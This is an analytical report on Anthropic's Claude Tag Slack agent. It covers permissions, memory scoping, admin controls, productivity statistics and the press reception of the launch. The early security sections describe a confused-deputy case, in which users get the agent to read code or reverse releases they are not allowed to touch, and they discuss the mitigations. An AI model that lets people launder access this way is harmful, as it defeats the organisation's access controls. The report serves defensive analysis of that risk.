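Dern (2026), in *Claude Tag*, gives the example of a company with a private channel for the launch of a billing feature. In that channel, Claude can query the analytics warehouse (the company's central database for reporting) and read two code repositories. A marketer joins to help with the launch. Nobody has given her access to the warehouse or the code, but no system checks her own permissions when she asks Claude for something. She can ask how many large customers signed up last week and get the answer. She could also ask Claude to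 read the source code of the checkout service.

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority than its user carries out a request that the user could not have made directly. Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, calls it "authorization laundering" and gives the example of a product manager who gets Claude to reverse a software release. Dern's and Borah's cases are invented, and their employers, Oasis Security and Akto, sell products for controlling AI agents. But Anthropic describes the mechanism in much the same way.

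Users also can't extend Claude's access with their own permissions. A senior engineer who can change the production database can't have Claude change it in a channel where Claude has read-only access. Tenable considers this a benefit because Claude can make changes only where an administrator has allowed them.

Tenable also points out that companies already run deployment bots and automated workflows under shared accounts. Sharing an account is riskier with Claude, because a deployment bot usually does a few fixed things, while Claude can attempt anything its credentials allow, and people only have to ask in ordinary language. Slack's GitHub integration instead uses each person's GitHub login.

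Anthropic's two reasons justify giving Claude its own accounts, but not ignoring the permissions of the person asking. Claude could use its own account and still refuse a request unless the person asking also had access. Anthropic plans to offer this as an "identity-aware overlay" for organisations with complicated clearance rules. It also plans to let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access. Borah wrote in August that Anthropic had released neither. In December Anthropic still listed as an advantage that what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked".

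Checking the permissions of the person asking would be hard to build. Tenable notes that nothing currently links the Slack user who typed @Claude to what that person may see in each connected tool. Nobody is asking when a scheduled job runs, so Anthropic would have to decide whose permissions to check. Even with the check, people could see data they aren't allowed to see, because Claude posts its answers to the whole channel. If Ana may see the sales figures and Ben may not, Ben can still read them in the channel when Ana asks for them.

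### How well Anthropic's replies answer the objection

Anthropic suggests that administrators limit Claude's access in each channel to what the channel's least-privileged member may see. This is the best approach in principle, because neither the person asking nor anyone reading the reply learns anything they shouldn't.

Under this approach, though, if one temporary worker in a channel of forty people has no access to the warehouse, Claude can't have access either. Administrators also have to reconsider the setting every time somebody joins. As Dern puts it, "A Slack invite is now an access grant." People invite colleagues to channels for convenience, and few of them will think about what Claude can reach there.

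Anthropic's advice on how much access to give Claude is inconsistent. Zweben's post says the teams that get the most from Claude give it generous access from the start and cut back later. A few sentences later, it recommends starting with a basic set of tools in a few channels, reading the record of what Claude does, and adding access one grant at a time. The second approach is safer and close to what Borah and Tenable recommend.

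On the Enterprise plan, an Owner can also limit Claude to people with certain roles. Anyone else who tags Claude gets a private notice, and Claude does nothing. In July, Claude could not see these people's replies in a thread a colleague had started. By December, it could read them as background but would not act on them. Anyone in the channel can still read Claude's answers, whatever their role.

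Administrators can also keep powerful credentials in private channels, where an existing member has to add anyone new. Anthropic warns them that attaching access to a public channel gives it to anyone who joins. Tenable recommends requiring approval for invitations to sensitive channels and regularly reviewing membership and Claude's access together.

Together these measures are probably enough for a company that gives Claude read-only access to ordinary tools and reserves a few private channels for riskier work. They are a poor fit for a company where members of the same team have different clearances. They also don't address Curity's objection that Claude's credentials stay valid between tasks and so could be misused at any time, through a mistake or an attack. Curity would prefer credentials that expire when each task ends.

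### Which identity applies where

Each private channel has its own Claude identity. Claude in the legal team's private channel can't access code unless an administrator has allowed it there, and Claude in a private engineering channel can't read legal documents restricted to the legal channel.

All the public channels in a workspace share one identity, but an administrator can give a single public channel extra tools. At launch, Anthropic's help page described such extras only for private channels. By mid-July, the documentation also covered public ones.

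In a one-to-one direct message, Claude runs on the member's own Claude account, and tools record its work under the member's name. Pull requests are an exception because the Claude GitHub App is still their author, although Claude can work only in repositories the member has connected. In a group direct message, Claude goes back to its own service accounts, with the access that applies across the workspace.

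When Pluto Security's testers sent Claude a direct message in July, it refused to do anything until they connected a Claude account. By December, a member without an account could use Claude in direct messages for up to seven days at the company's expense, if the company allowed it. Anthropic says that during that time Claude acts under its own identity and can reach whatever it could reach in a new channel that member created.

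### How settings from different levels combine

Administrators set Claude's access at three levels, which Anthropic calls scopes: all of Slack, one workspace, or one channel. They usually grant it through an access bundle, which is a named set of credentials, allowed websites, repositories, plugins and instructions for one kind of work. A support bundle, for example, might give access to the ticket system and the customer database. The same bundle can apply in many places.

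A channel receives every bundle that applies to it, to its workspace and to all of Slack. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* gives different rules for what happens when they overlap:

- **Credentials:** if two bundles hold a credential for the same service, Claude uses the one from the narrowest scope. A channel's credential takes priority over the workspace's, which takes priority over the one for all of Slack. If the service rejects it, Claude doesn't try the other.
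- **Repositories and plugins:** these add up, so the channel gets everything from all its bundles.
- **Instructions:** Claude reads them all, starting with those for all of Slack, then the workspace's, then the channel's.

Take a company whose administrator attaches a read-only key for the data warehouse to the whole workspace. The data team also has to correct records, so the administrator attaches a key with write access to its private channel, #data-team. Requests then work out as follows:

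| Request | In #general | In #data-team |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Count last week's sign-ups | Works, with the read-only key | Works, with the write key |
| Correct a wrong record | The warehouse refuses | Works, with the write key |
| Count sign-ups after the write key has expired | Works, with the read-only key | Fails, although the read-only key is still valid |

Claude uses the write key in #data-team even to count sign-ups, so it could change data if it misunderstands a request for a number. The write key must also cover everything the team needs to read. If it covers only the customer records, the data team loses access to the sales records that everyone in #general can still query.

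The credential rule can also reduce access. If the administrator attaches a weaker key to a channel, Claude uses it there instead of the workspace's key. A channel can add repositories, but it can't remove the workspace's. If the workspace has access to the website's code and #data-team adds the data team's own repository, Claude can use both in #data-team. Pluto Security warns that one bundle containing "all repos", attached to all of Slack, reaches every channel, including those the administrator meant to restrict. To prevent this, the administrator has to attach repositories only to the individual workspaces or channels where people need them. Each channel's settings page lists everything that applies there, so it is a better place to check than the bundles.

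If two credentials for the same service are at the same scope, administrators can't choose which one Claude uses, and Anthropic advises them to avoid this.

Owners can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern. With a rule for names beginning with "inc-", Claude joins each new public incident channel with the incident tools ready. But anyone who can rename a channel can change what Claude can reach in it, and Anthropic tells administrators not to attach powerful credentials to broad patterns.

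Unlike access settings, instructions don't enforce anything. An administrator can write that Claude must never edit customer records, and Claude will normally comply, but Anthropic describes instructions as guidance and tells administrators to block actions through access settings. In the example, the read-only key protects the records in #general.

### What Claude remembers

Claude's memory consists of short notes that it keeps between sessions. People can tell it to remember something, such as that reports should go out as tables. It also saves facts on its own, such as a decision made in the channel, but it chooses which ones, so Anthropic advises people to say explicitly when something must last. Long notes leave less room for others. Claude can also look back through transcripts of earlier sessions in the channel, but it can't search their full text, so people have to give it a date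 or topic.

There are two kinds of notes. Channel notes cover one channel, for instance who is responsible for what. Workspace notes cover matters such as company-wide conventions, and Claude reads them in every channel of the workspace. By December, Anthropic described these rules:

| Where Claude is working | Notes it reads | Notes it can add to |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Public channel | The channel's and the workspace's | The channel's and the workspace's |
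| Private channel | The channel's and the workspace's | The channel's only |
| One-to-one direct message | Those for that conversation | Those for that conversation |

Information can therefore pass from a public channel into a private one, but not back. Claude keeps no notes for the organisation as a whole, so nothing passes between workspaces this way.

In July, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, the workspace automatically shared all memory from public channels, so anyone who asked in #analytics could learn of a decision recorded in #data-eng. By December, they could do so only if Claude had saved the decision as a workspace note.

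Anyone in a channel can ask Claude to list what it remembers there and to correct or forget an entry. This makes mistakes easy to fix, but it also lets any member change what Claude tells the others. An Owner can use the administrator settings to view, edit and delete Claude's notes for any channel or workspace.

As of August, according to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, Claude no longer read a note after it was deleted, but Anthropic kept earlier versions until the customer deleted all the data for that channel or workspace. Deleting a channel in Slack also deletes its channel notes, but not any workspace notes that Claude saved from it.

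**When a channel changes between public and private.** In December, a channel kept its own notes whether it became private or public. When a public channel became private, Claude could still use those notes there but could no longer add to the workspace notes from it. Anything Claude had already saved to the workspace notes remained available everywhere, so an Owner had to find and delete whatever should now be confidential.

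In July, if a private channel became public, new sessions stopped reading the notes from when it was private. Under the December rule, Claude keeps reading them, so anyone who joins can ask what it remembers and may see those notes. Before members make a channel public, it's safer to have Claude list its notes and remove any that newcomers shouldn't see.

### Does a sales Claude keep secrets from an engineering Claude?

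Anthropic said when it launched Claude Tag that everything, including Claude's memories, would stay within the channels that administrators defined. A Claude set up for sales would not share memories with one set up for engineering, or give engineers access to sales data or tools. Fortune (2026) reported the same promise, using human resources and engineering as the example.

The promise holds for a private sales channel under both the July and the December rules, because Claude saves what it learns there only to that channel's notes, and engineers outside the channel can't ask for them. In Pluto Security's test, a fact saved in a private channel also did not come up in a public one.

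The promise was wrong at first for two public channels. In July, the sales and engineering channels shared one memory, and a sales manager would not have learned this from the announcement. By December, the promise was partly right. Claude keeps the sales channel's own notes in that channel, but anything it saves as a workspace note also reaches engineering, and Claude usually decides which kind of note to write.

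The promise about tools has the same limit. If an administrator attaches the customer database to a public sales channel, an engineer can join the channel and ask Claude for the data. To get what the launch post describes, a company has to make the sales channel private and attach the sales tools only there. Fortune reported that Anthropic suggested handling personnel data in direct messages, which nobody else in the company sees in Slack.

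### Who controls Claude's access

At launch, the Owners of the company's Claude organisation made most of these decisions. Anthropic later added two roles, available only on the Enterprise plan, so that large companies could share the work. A Claude Tag admin manages bundles and most channel and workspace settings. A channel manager sets up particular channels and can add only repositories where their own GitHub account has admin rights.

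The ordinary Admin role, by contrast, lost powers. According to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, in July an Admin could edit the credentials in a bundle and change who could use Claude. By December the role gave no more control over Claude Tag than channel membership does.

The main controls in December were:

| Control | Who holds it | Plan |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Connect a Slack workspace | Owner | Team and Enterprise |
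| Limit Claude to people with an account in the company's Claude organisation | Owner | Team |
| Limit Claude to people with certain roles | Owner | Enterprise |
| Create bundles and choose where they apply | Owner; Claude Tag admin | Team and Enterprise; Claude Tag admins on Enterprise only |
| Turn Claude on or off in a workspace or channel | Owner; Claude Tag admin | Team and Enterprise; Claude Tag admins on Enterprise only |
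| Block channels by name, or limit which public channels Claude can search | Owner | Team and Enterprise |
| Turn off direct messages | Owner | Team and Enterprise |
| Edit or delete memory files in settings | Owner | Team and Enterprise |
| Choose one channel's repositories, credentials and default model | Owner; Claude Tag admin; channel manager | Team and Enterprise; the two delegated roles on Enterprise only |
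| Write one channel's instructions | The same people, and channel members unless an administrator blocks them | Team and Enterprise |
| Save and correct channel notes | Anyone in the channel | Team and Enterprise |

Owners also set the spending limits. Members can add plugins to their channel unless an administrator has blocked this, but they can't give Claude new credentials or repositories.

Every built-in role includes permission to use Claude Tag, so turning on the role restriction does not by itself exclude anyone with a built-in role. To exclude someone, an Owner has to move them to a custom role without the permission. A person who belongs to several groups will still have access if any of their roles includes the permission.

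For a trial, an Owner can turn Claude off in all channels and then turn it on in a few. Channels with outsiders have a separate setting. By default, Claude doesn't answer in a channel that includes a Slack guest, and in July it could not work at all in a channel shared with another company. By December an administrator could allow it in both kinds of channel with "Channel only" access, which removes everything Claude would inherit from the workspace or from all of Slack, including workspace notes. Claude keeps the channel's own notes and tools, and outsiders can ask it to use them, so an administrator should check them before turning Claude on.

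In December, an Owner could limit Claude's search to the channels it had joined but could not turn search off entirely. No one could specify which members of a channel were allowed to use Claude there. To let only five of a channel's forty members use Claude with the warehouse, a company had to create a private channel for those five and attach the warehouse there.

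## Anthropic's evidence from its own use, including the 65% figure

Most of Anthropic's evidence that Claude Tag is useful comes from its own staff, who used an internal version for months before customers could buy the product. The best-known figure is in the launch post, where Anthropic said that 65% of its product team's code "is created by our internal version of Claude Tag".

Anthropic didn't explain in the post how it calculated the 65% figure. It didn't say whether it had counted lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests. The only indication of the period is "today", which could mean that week or the past quarter. "Created" might cover only changes that Claude wrote alone, or also changes that Claude began and an engineer largely rewrote. Anthropic also didn't say how much of the code a person had reviewed.

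The 65% figure covers one team using one internal tool. The team works for the company that makes the tool and can have it changed when it falls short, so other companies shouldn't expect to reach the same share.

### Pull requests or lines of code

Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, wrote on X as @_catwu on launch day that the internal version "merges 65% of product PRs", meaning pull requests. She again used pull requests as the unit about a week later, in an interview published by Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The 65% is therefore probably a share of pull requests, which can be very different from a share of code.

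Suppose that a team merges 100 pull requests in a month. Claude's 65 are short, at 40 lines each, and the 35 from people average 200 lines:

- Claude: 65 × 40 = 2,600 lines
- people: 35 × 200 = 7,000 lines
- Claude's share of the lines: 2,600 ÷ 9,600 = 27%

If the sizes were the other way round, Claude would account for 90% of the lines. Wu's account of how her colleagues divide their work suggests the first case is closer to the truth. She told Willison that Claude Code is still best for the most complex tasks, while Claude Tag is good for work such as bug reports that engineers would otherwise start by hand. Bug fixes are often short. But Anthropic has not published the sizes, so nobody outside the company can convert the 65% into lines.

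### How the claim changed in retelling

Anthropic itself used several verbs to describe the 65% figure. In the video behind GoTranscript's *How Claude Tag Helps Engineering Teams Ship Faster (Full Transcript)*, the presenter says that Claude Tag "opens" 65% of the company's product pull requests. The team may still reject some of these. If Claude opens 65 of 100 pull requests and the team rejects 20 of those and 5 of the others, Claude accounts for only 60% of the merged ones (45 of 75). Claude's share of both opened and merged pull requests could be 65%, but only if the team accepts Claude's proposals about as often as everyone else's.

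The strongest version of this claim appeared in Fortune. In *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, Nolan (2026) wrote that, according to Wu, Claude Tag was "approving and incorporating" 65% of the code changes the product team submits. Read literally, this means that other people write the code and Claude decides whether to accept it. But the phrase may be a paraphrase of "merges", which can mean either that Claude's changes end up in the product or that Claude performs the merge.

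Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar described a review process to Willison that doesn't fit the literal reading. The most important parts of Claude Code have code owners, named people who must approve every change to them. Anthropic's automated reviewer also checks every pull request, and it is increasingly the only reviewer for changes to the product's "outer layers". Wu said the team took more than six months to reach this point. It began with people reviewing everything, then ended human review for one set of files at a time, once the automated reviewer was catching every issue in them. After an incident, the team adds the pull request that caused it to the reviewer's tests.

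So some of Claude Tag's changes probably reach users without a person having read them, but neither Wu nor Shihipar said how many. The reviewer is a separate tool from Claude Tag. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says the company still wants people to review legal questions, security-sensitive code and matters of product taste.

Willison asked whether the 65% applied to all of Anthropic or just to Claude Code, and Wu said it was for the product engineering team. In his summary of the interview, Willison nevertheless attributes it to the Claude Code team.

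### How much of Anthropic's code AI writes

The 65% figure excludes code that engineers produce with Claude Code, so the share of Anthropic's code written by AI is higher. In May 2026, the most recent month with a company-wide figure, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to *When AI builds itself*, a report from Anthropic's research institute. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025.

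This figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experiments that never reach production.

Outsiders had already objected to the looser definition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said it was "absolutely true" that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, then qualified this with "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes the unqualified claim and points out that the result depends heavily on what one counts, such as whether one includes code that was merely useful along the way.

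InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) gave a newer figure for one product, reporting in October that Claude wrote roughly 90% of Claude Code. In September, Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). That figure measures who directs the work, so it isn't a newer estimate of the share of code Claude writes.

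The 80% figure has also been misreported. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrected a widely shared post that had presented a share of code as a share of employees.

### Where the eightfold figure comes from

On launch day, State of AI wrote in one sentence that an internal Claude Tag now writes 65% of the product team's new code and that Anthropic's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as a few years ago. The launch post contains only the 65% figure. The eightfold figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June, nearly three weeks before the launch.

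Anthropic gives two baselines for the eightfold increase. In the introduction it compares engineers' current output with 2021–2025, but in the detailed discussion it says that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The choice matters because output was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to rise. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, uses 2021–2024 as the baseline and gives the last three quarters as 2.5, 5.8 and 8 times that level. The 2024 comparison is therefore the better one to use.

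The two figures don't show that Claude Tag accounts for 65% of the rise. The eightfold figure counts lines of code from everyone at Anthropic who contributes code, whichever tool they use, and the 65% is probably a count of one team's pull requests. Part of the rise also came before Claude Tag. Output had already reached 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, and the presenter in Anthropic's video says the company has been tagging Claude for "most of this year".

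A share also doesn't measure growth. If a team merges 100 pull requests a week and its engineers make 65 of them with Claude Code, moving those 65 jobs to Claude Tag would raise Claude Tag's share from zero to 65% while the team's output stayed at 100. Something like this very likely happened at Anthropic, at least in part, since Wu describes Claude Tag as taking over bug reports that engineers used to start in Claude Code.

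How much code output grew depends on the unit of measurement. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, from January 2026, reported a 67% increase in pull requests merged per engineer per day, while Kwa gives a much larger increase in lines of code for the previous quarter. The two figures don't share a stated baseline, but if both are roughly right, the average pull request had become about one and a half times as long.

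### Whether more code means more useful work

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity. It also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

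There is good reason to discount such answers. Kwa recalls a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. But it is still relevant that the developers misjudged how AI affected their speed.

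Kwa's own estimate starts from the eightfold figure and asks how much more a researcher gets done overall. Coding is only part of the job, so the simplest model raises the growth in code to the power of the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding:

- growth in code: 8
- share of time spent coding before AI: 0.5
- growth in total output: 8^0.5 = 2.83

The one-half is a guess based on what people Kwa asked found reasonable, and the result is sensitive to it. The same formula gives 1.87 with a share of 0.3 and 4.29 with a share of 0.7. Kwa found that the result is much less sensitive to how well extra code can replace the other work, which is also uncertain. It stays within about 3% of 2.83 across a wide range of cases, whether extra code is of little use without more of the other work or can largely replace it.

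Kwa then lowers the estimate for two reasons. AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most, which lowers the result to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's rough middle value, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in output to about twofold.

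Some of the code may also be of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check, neither of which anyone would have written by hand. After accounting for all this, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though Kwa warns that colleagues at METR disagree. The estimate also assumes that AI doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's work, so the true figure could be higher.

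A gain of two or three times is still very large, but it is an estimate for researchers using all of Anthropic's coding tools, so it can't be credited to Claude Tag.

METR (2026) found a similar gap between speed on particular tasks and overall productivity. It estimated that in January 2026, seven of its technical staff completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster when they used Claude Code. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people use AI most where it helps most and take on jobs they would have skipped if they had to do them by hand. For example, someone who finishes a ten-hour job in one hour hasn't gained nine hours if the job was worth only one hour of their time.

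The best evidence that the extra code at Anthropic is useful comes from a case where the company measured the result. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in its API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That estimate is hard to check, but the drop in errors benefits customers regardless of how much code it took.

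More code also has to get through review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said in March 2026 that code output per engineer had tripled in a year, that review had become a bottleneck and that reviewers only skimmed many pull requests. After Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic also looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. This is better evidence than the increase in comments, because comments are easier to produce than good code.

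The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Spotify's *When AI writes the code, who decides what ships?* cites a 442% increase in the median time code spends in review and a 31% increase in pull requests merged without review, and concludes that code volume has risen while quality has fallen. Anthropic's staff describe their own code more favourably. Many thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

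By October, the volume of code changes at Anthropic was straining its tools as well as its reviewers. Anthropic said that merges to its main repository had grown from about 2,500 to more than 30,000 a day, and that it had replaced git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, with its own system. InfoQ describes one Claude Code pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The activity is real, but merges and review rounds can increase without customers getting anything more.

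### Three employees' accounts from August 2026

Claude Tag's value outside programming is harder to measure, and Anthropic relies on individual stories to show it. In a post of 28 August, Anthropic described how three employees in marketing, operations and legal work use Claude Tag. The company chose the cases, and nobody did the same work without Claude for comparison. Anthropic adds that results vary with the task, the connected tools and the setup. The accounts are most useful for their details about where the time went and what people still had to do.

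The document that Hema Thanki requested in the marketing thread described earlier took 45 minutes to produce. Claude drafted it in about two minutes, and Thanki spent most of the remaining time checking and correcting it. She had asked for one page explaining a new feature and got two. When she asked whether everything in it was correct, Claude separated the claims it had verified in public documentation from its own framing, which it said the product lead should approve. Thanki supplied two official sources, and Claude rewrote a section to match them.

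She then noticed that Claude had seen only part of the thread, which had skewed the document, so she pasted in the rest. The document went through four versions. The 45 minutes do not include the product lead's review or any changes that followed.

Steph Soderborg wanted to tell sales staff that a feature their customers had requested was about to launch. She told Claude what counted as a match and gave it an example of the output she wanted. In about 26 minutes, Claude tried about 20 versions of the search and returned roughly 24 accounts, each with the name of the person who had asked and a link to the request.

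Claude couldn't open the company's product-feedback hub, so it searched Slack for mentions of the hub's entries. It also merged in a list that another internal assistant had already posted, so the 26 minutes don't measure Claude Tag working alone. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone checked for customers that the list had missed.

**A report on a week of product problems.** Soderborg next asked Claude for every problem that enterprise customers had reported in the previous week. After about 50 minutes, Claude posted 23 open issues and 14 resolved ones, condensed from about 120 raw findings. When she asked it to check its work, it found 15 more, which gives some idea of how much Claude misses.

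The first report therefore had 37 of the 52 issues (71%) that Claude had found after one further request. The true share may be lower, because Claude did the checking itself and nobody compared the final list with an independent one. Soderborg estimated that the job would have taken her at least a week, if she had done it at all. If she wouldn't have done it, Claude gave her an additional report but saved her no time.

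Anthropic's lawyers check marketing material before it goes out, and dozens of items can arrive in the days before a launch. Molly Villagra, a product counsel, set up a channel where marketers post a link to a document and Claude reviews it first. Claude looks for problems such as unsupported claims, checks facts against company documents and the web, and works through the corrections with the marketer. It then tags a lawyer for anything that still needs a lawyer's review. Anthropic says this cut the turnaround from a day or longer to 30 minutes per item.

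Turnaround includes waiting time, so a document that took a day may have needed only twenty minutes of a lawyer's attention. The lawyers therefore probably saved much less time than the marketers did. Villagra also continues to work on the setup. When Claude flagged three points in a newsletter and then settled one itself, she told it to try to verify such points in future before leaving them to others. Every Friday Claude reviews the lawyers' feedback and proposes changes to its instructions, which she has to approve.

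For legal review, the number of bad claims that get through matters at least as much as speed, and Anthropic does not report that number. The company could estimate it by having a lawyer independently review a random sample of the items Claude passed.

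## How the press, analysts and users received the launch

Engadget and Fortune published articles on Claude Tag at 1:00 and 1:01 p.m. Eastern time on 23 June, so Anthropic had probably briefed reporters beforehand. Few people outside the company could have used the product by then, and much of the first day's coverage repeated the announcement. Developers were more critical, especially on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

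### What reporters added to the announcement

Reuters covered the launch as business news, in a report that BNN Bloomberg published. It said that demand from businesses had helped raise Anthropic's valuation to $965 billion, more than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing that month. Cat Wu told Reuters that many of the capabilities already existed and that the powerful part was being able to tag Claude like a coworker. She had given her own Claude access to her Gmail, and it messaged her in Slack, where she replies faster, whenever somebody important emailed her.

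In Fortune, Nolan called Claude Tag a virtual employee and said companies had been slow to adopt AI because of untrained staff, data scattered across teams and fear of leaks. Nolan reported that Anthropic hoped to ease some of these problems by putting Claude where people already work. This should help with training, since people in Slack already know how to tag a colleague, but it does less for scattered data, because an administrator still has to connect each tool. Nolan also cited spending data on more than 50,000 American companies from Ramp, which sells corporate cards. In May, 34.4% of them paid for Anthropic's services and 32.3% for OpenAI's, the first time Anthropic had led.

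SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Tag, a more capable AI teammate* (2026) came out that evening and used the same phrase, "virtual employee", and the same Ramp figures. It added a comment from Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who thought Slack would make Claude easier to accept because people there already work with colleagues they barely know. He also expected large productivity gains but gave no evidence for them.

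TechCrunch focused on how Claude learns about a company from its Slack messages, and Quartz (2026) cited TechCrunch for the point that memory set Claude Tag apart. The Next Web called it "always-on". In Engadget's *Sorry, Slackbot. Claude Is Taking Your Job*, Moon (2026) joked about the threat to Slack's own assistant. Two days later, TechRadar published *Bringing Claude Tag into Slack is about making AI multiplayer* (Hale, 2026), whose headline closely matches a statement Slack's general manager, Rob Seaman, had given the press.

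Mueller's comment and the interviews with Wu were the main original reporting. Reuters, Fortune and SiliconANGLE quoted no customers, and none of their reporters described trying Claude Tag.

### Mistakes about what Claude can read

Some writers took the comparison with an employee too far. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Tag Replaces Slack App With Always-On AI Teammate*, asked readers to imagine a new hire who reads every message in every channel and remembers everything. Gadget Review's *Claude Tag Turns Slack Into an AI-Powered Company Brain* similarly compared it to a colleague who had read every message while you were on holiday.

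Claude's reading and memory are much more limited than that. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that companies grant access to "selected channels", so a careful reader could have avoided the mistake. But the mistake is understandable, because Anthropic also described Claude learning automatically from other channels.

TechFinitive's *Introducing Slack's newest team member* made the opposite error by stating that Claude can't use one channel's memory in another. At the time, that was true only of private channels. A reader who trusted the article could have let Claude save something in a public channel without realizing that anyone in the company could then ask Claude about it.

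Fortune and SiliconANGLE also described a single Claude identity for the whole company, which overlooks the separate identities in private channels.

### The case for doing the work in public

In her July interview with Willison, Wu described how her team passes work along. She tags Claude to make a first version of a feature and share a recording of the result. Then she brings in a designer, who asks for changes, and an engineer, who finishes the feature. They all work in the same thread, so nobody has to write a handover. Willison said he had understood how one person uses a coding agent but not how a team should, and that this seemed to be Anthropic's answer.

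Thariq Shihipar added that people learn from watching each other use Claude, and that an audience discourages careless work. Willison compared this to Midjourney, an image generator whose users learned to write better prompts because they had to write them in public Discord channels. The comparison is reasonable, though an audience may also put off employees who are unsure how to phrase a request.

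Memory saves people from repeating themselves. Wu gave the example of a team that wants Claude to investigate outages but ignore warnings. One person says so in the channel, and Claude follows that instruction for everyone from then on.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) made the broadest claim for the product. In a post on X on launch day, he called it the third major redesign of how people use language models, after the website and the app on the user's computer. He described it as a "self-contained, persistent, asynchronous entity with org-wide tools and context". He wrote that it takes a while to understand, "but it works and it is awesome", provided a lot of engineering is done to get the tools, memory and security right. He gave no example of a task it had done.

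Many people mocked the post as extravagant praise for a Slack bot. Theo, a YouTuber who runs several agents of his own in Discord, defended it in a video called *The next paradigm shift (according to Karpathy)*. According to a written summary of the video, he thinks the important idea is that the channel determines what an agent knows and which tools it has. Claude Code separates only general settings from project settings, and teams are rarely organised that way. Theo had to set up a separate container (an isolated software environment) for each channel to keep his own agents' contexts apart. An earlier agent had used one continuous conversation for everything, so a job scheduled for 11 a.m. would interrupt whatever he was discussing with it.

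Theo's argument is more specific than Karpathy's, and he had run into the problem himself. His argument supports the design, but his own agents also show that people were already building similar tools without Anthropic.

Miessler went further than either of them in *I Think AGI Just Happened*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can. Miessler had predicted in March that a commercial product would soon join a company the way a new employee does, taking instructions from a manager and delivering results, and he thought Claude Tag fit that description. But the way an agent is installed is weak evidence of whether it can do an employee's job. The marketing document described earlier, which took Hema Thanki four versions, is better evidence.

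### Whether it was only a renamed Slack app

On Hacker News, one early commenter called Claude Tag "a minor feature update to a slack plugin". Another found it strange to create a brand name for tagging an app. Several said they already had something similar through Cursor, Telegram or the open-source agent Hermes, and one said their company had ten agents in Slack.

Others replied that Anthropic had rewritten the app, and that memory and unprompted messages need careful tuning to avoid annoying people. One commenter said that an Anthropic employee, whom the commenter described as possibly biased, had called the shared version of Claude the company's biggest release since Claude Code.

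The commenters were right that the idea wasn't new, and Wu had said much the same to Reuters. But differences such as memory in channels make Claude Tag more than a new name for the earlier app. AlphaSignal's *The Real Claude Tag Question Is Context Ownership* argues that Anthropic's contribution was to make such an agent acceptable to a large company. Few teams want to handle storing an agent's credentials safely, restricting its network traffic, logging its actions and keeping it running themselves. That is a good reason to buy Claude Tag, and it also explains why programmers who enjoy that work were unimpressed.

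### Colleagues who take over a task

One worry on Hacker News was that a coworker would join a thread with a worse idea and steer Claude away from the original request. A commenter wanted a version history so that people could return to an earlier branch of the conversation.

Someone who appeared to work on the product answered that a company needs some trust among its staff to use it. They wrote that Claude can identify who started a conversation and who joined later, and that when people disagree it waits for them to settle the matter. They added that a colleague can't misuse the account of the person who started the conversation, because Claude acts under its own account.

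This covers open disagreement, but another commenter had asked about a colleague who adds a request, such as one more thing to include. Nobody has objected, so Claude has no reason to wait, and the task grows. Wu told Willison that her team was still working out the social rules for steering a shared session and that people mostly copied what others did. Since then, the Stop button and the command for moving a discussion to a new thread have given people some ways to recover if they notice the change in time.

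### Employee privacy

Gadget Review urged companies to settle their rules on data retention and employee privacy before using Claude Tag. A Hacker News commenter expected accidents from managers who tag Claude out of habit without thinking about who else can see the answer. Someone replied that each channel has its own Claude and that information from private channels doesn't leak into others.

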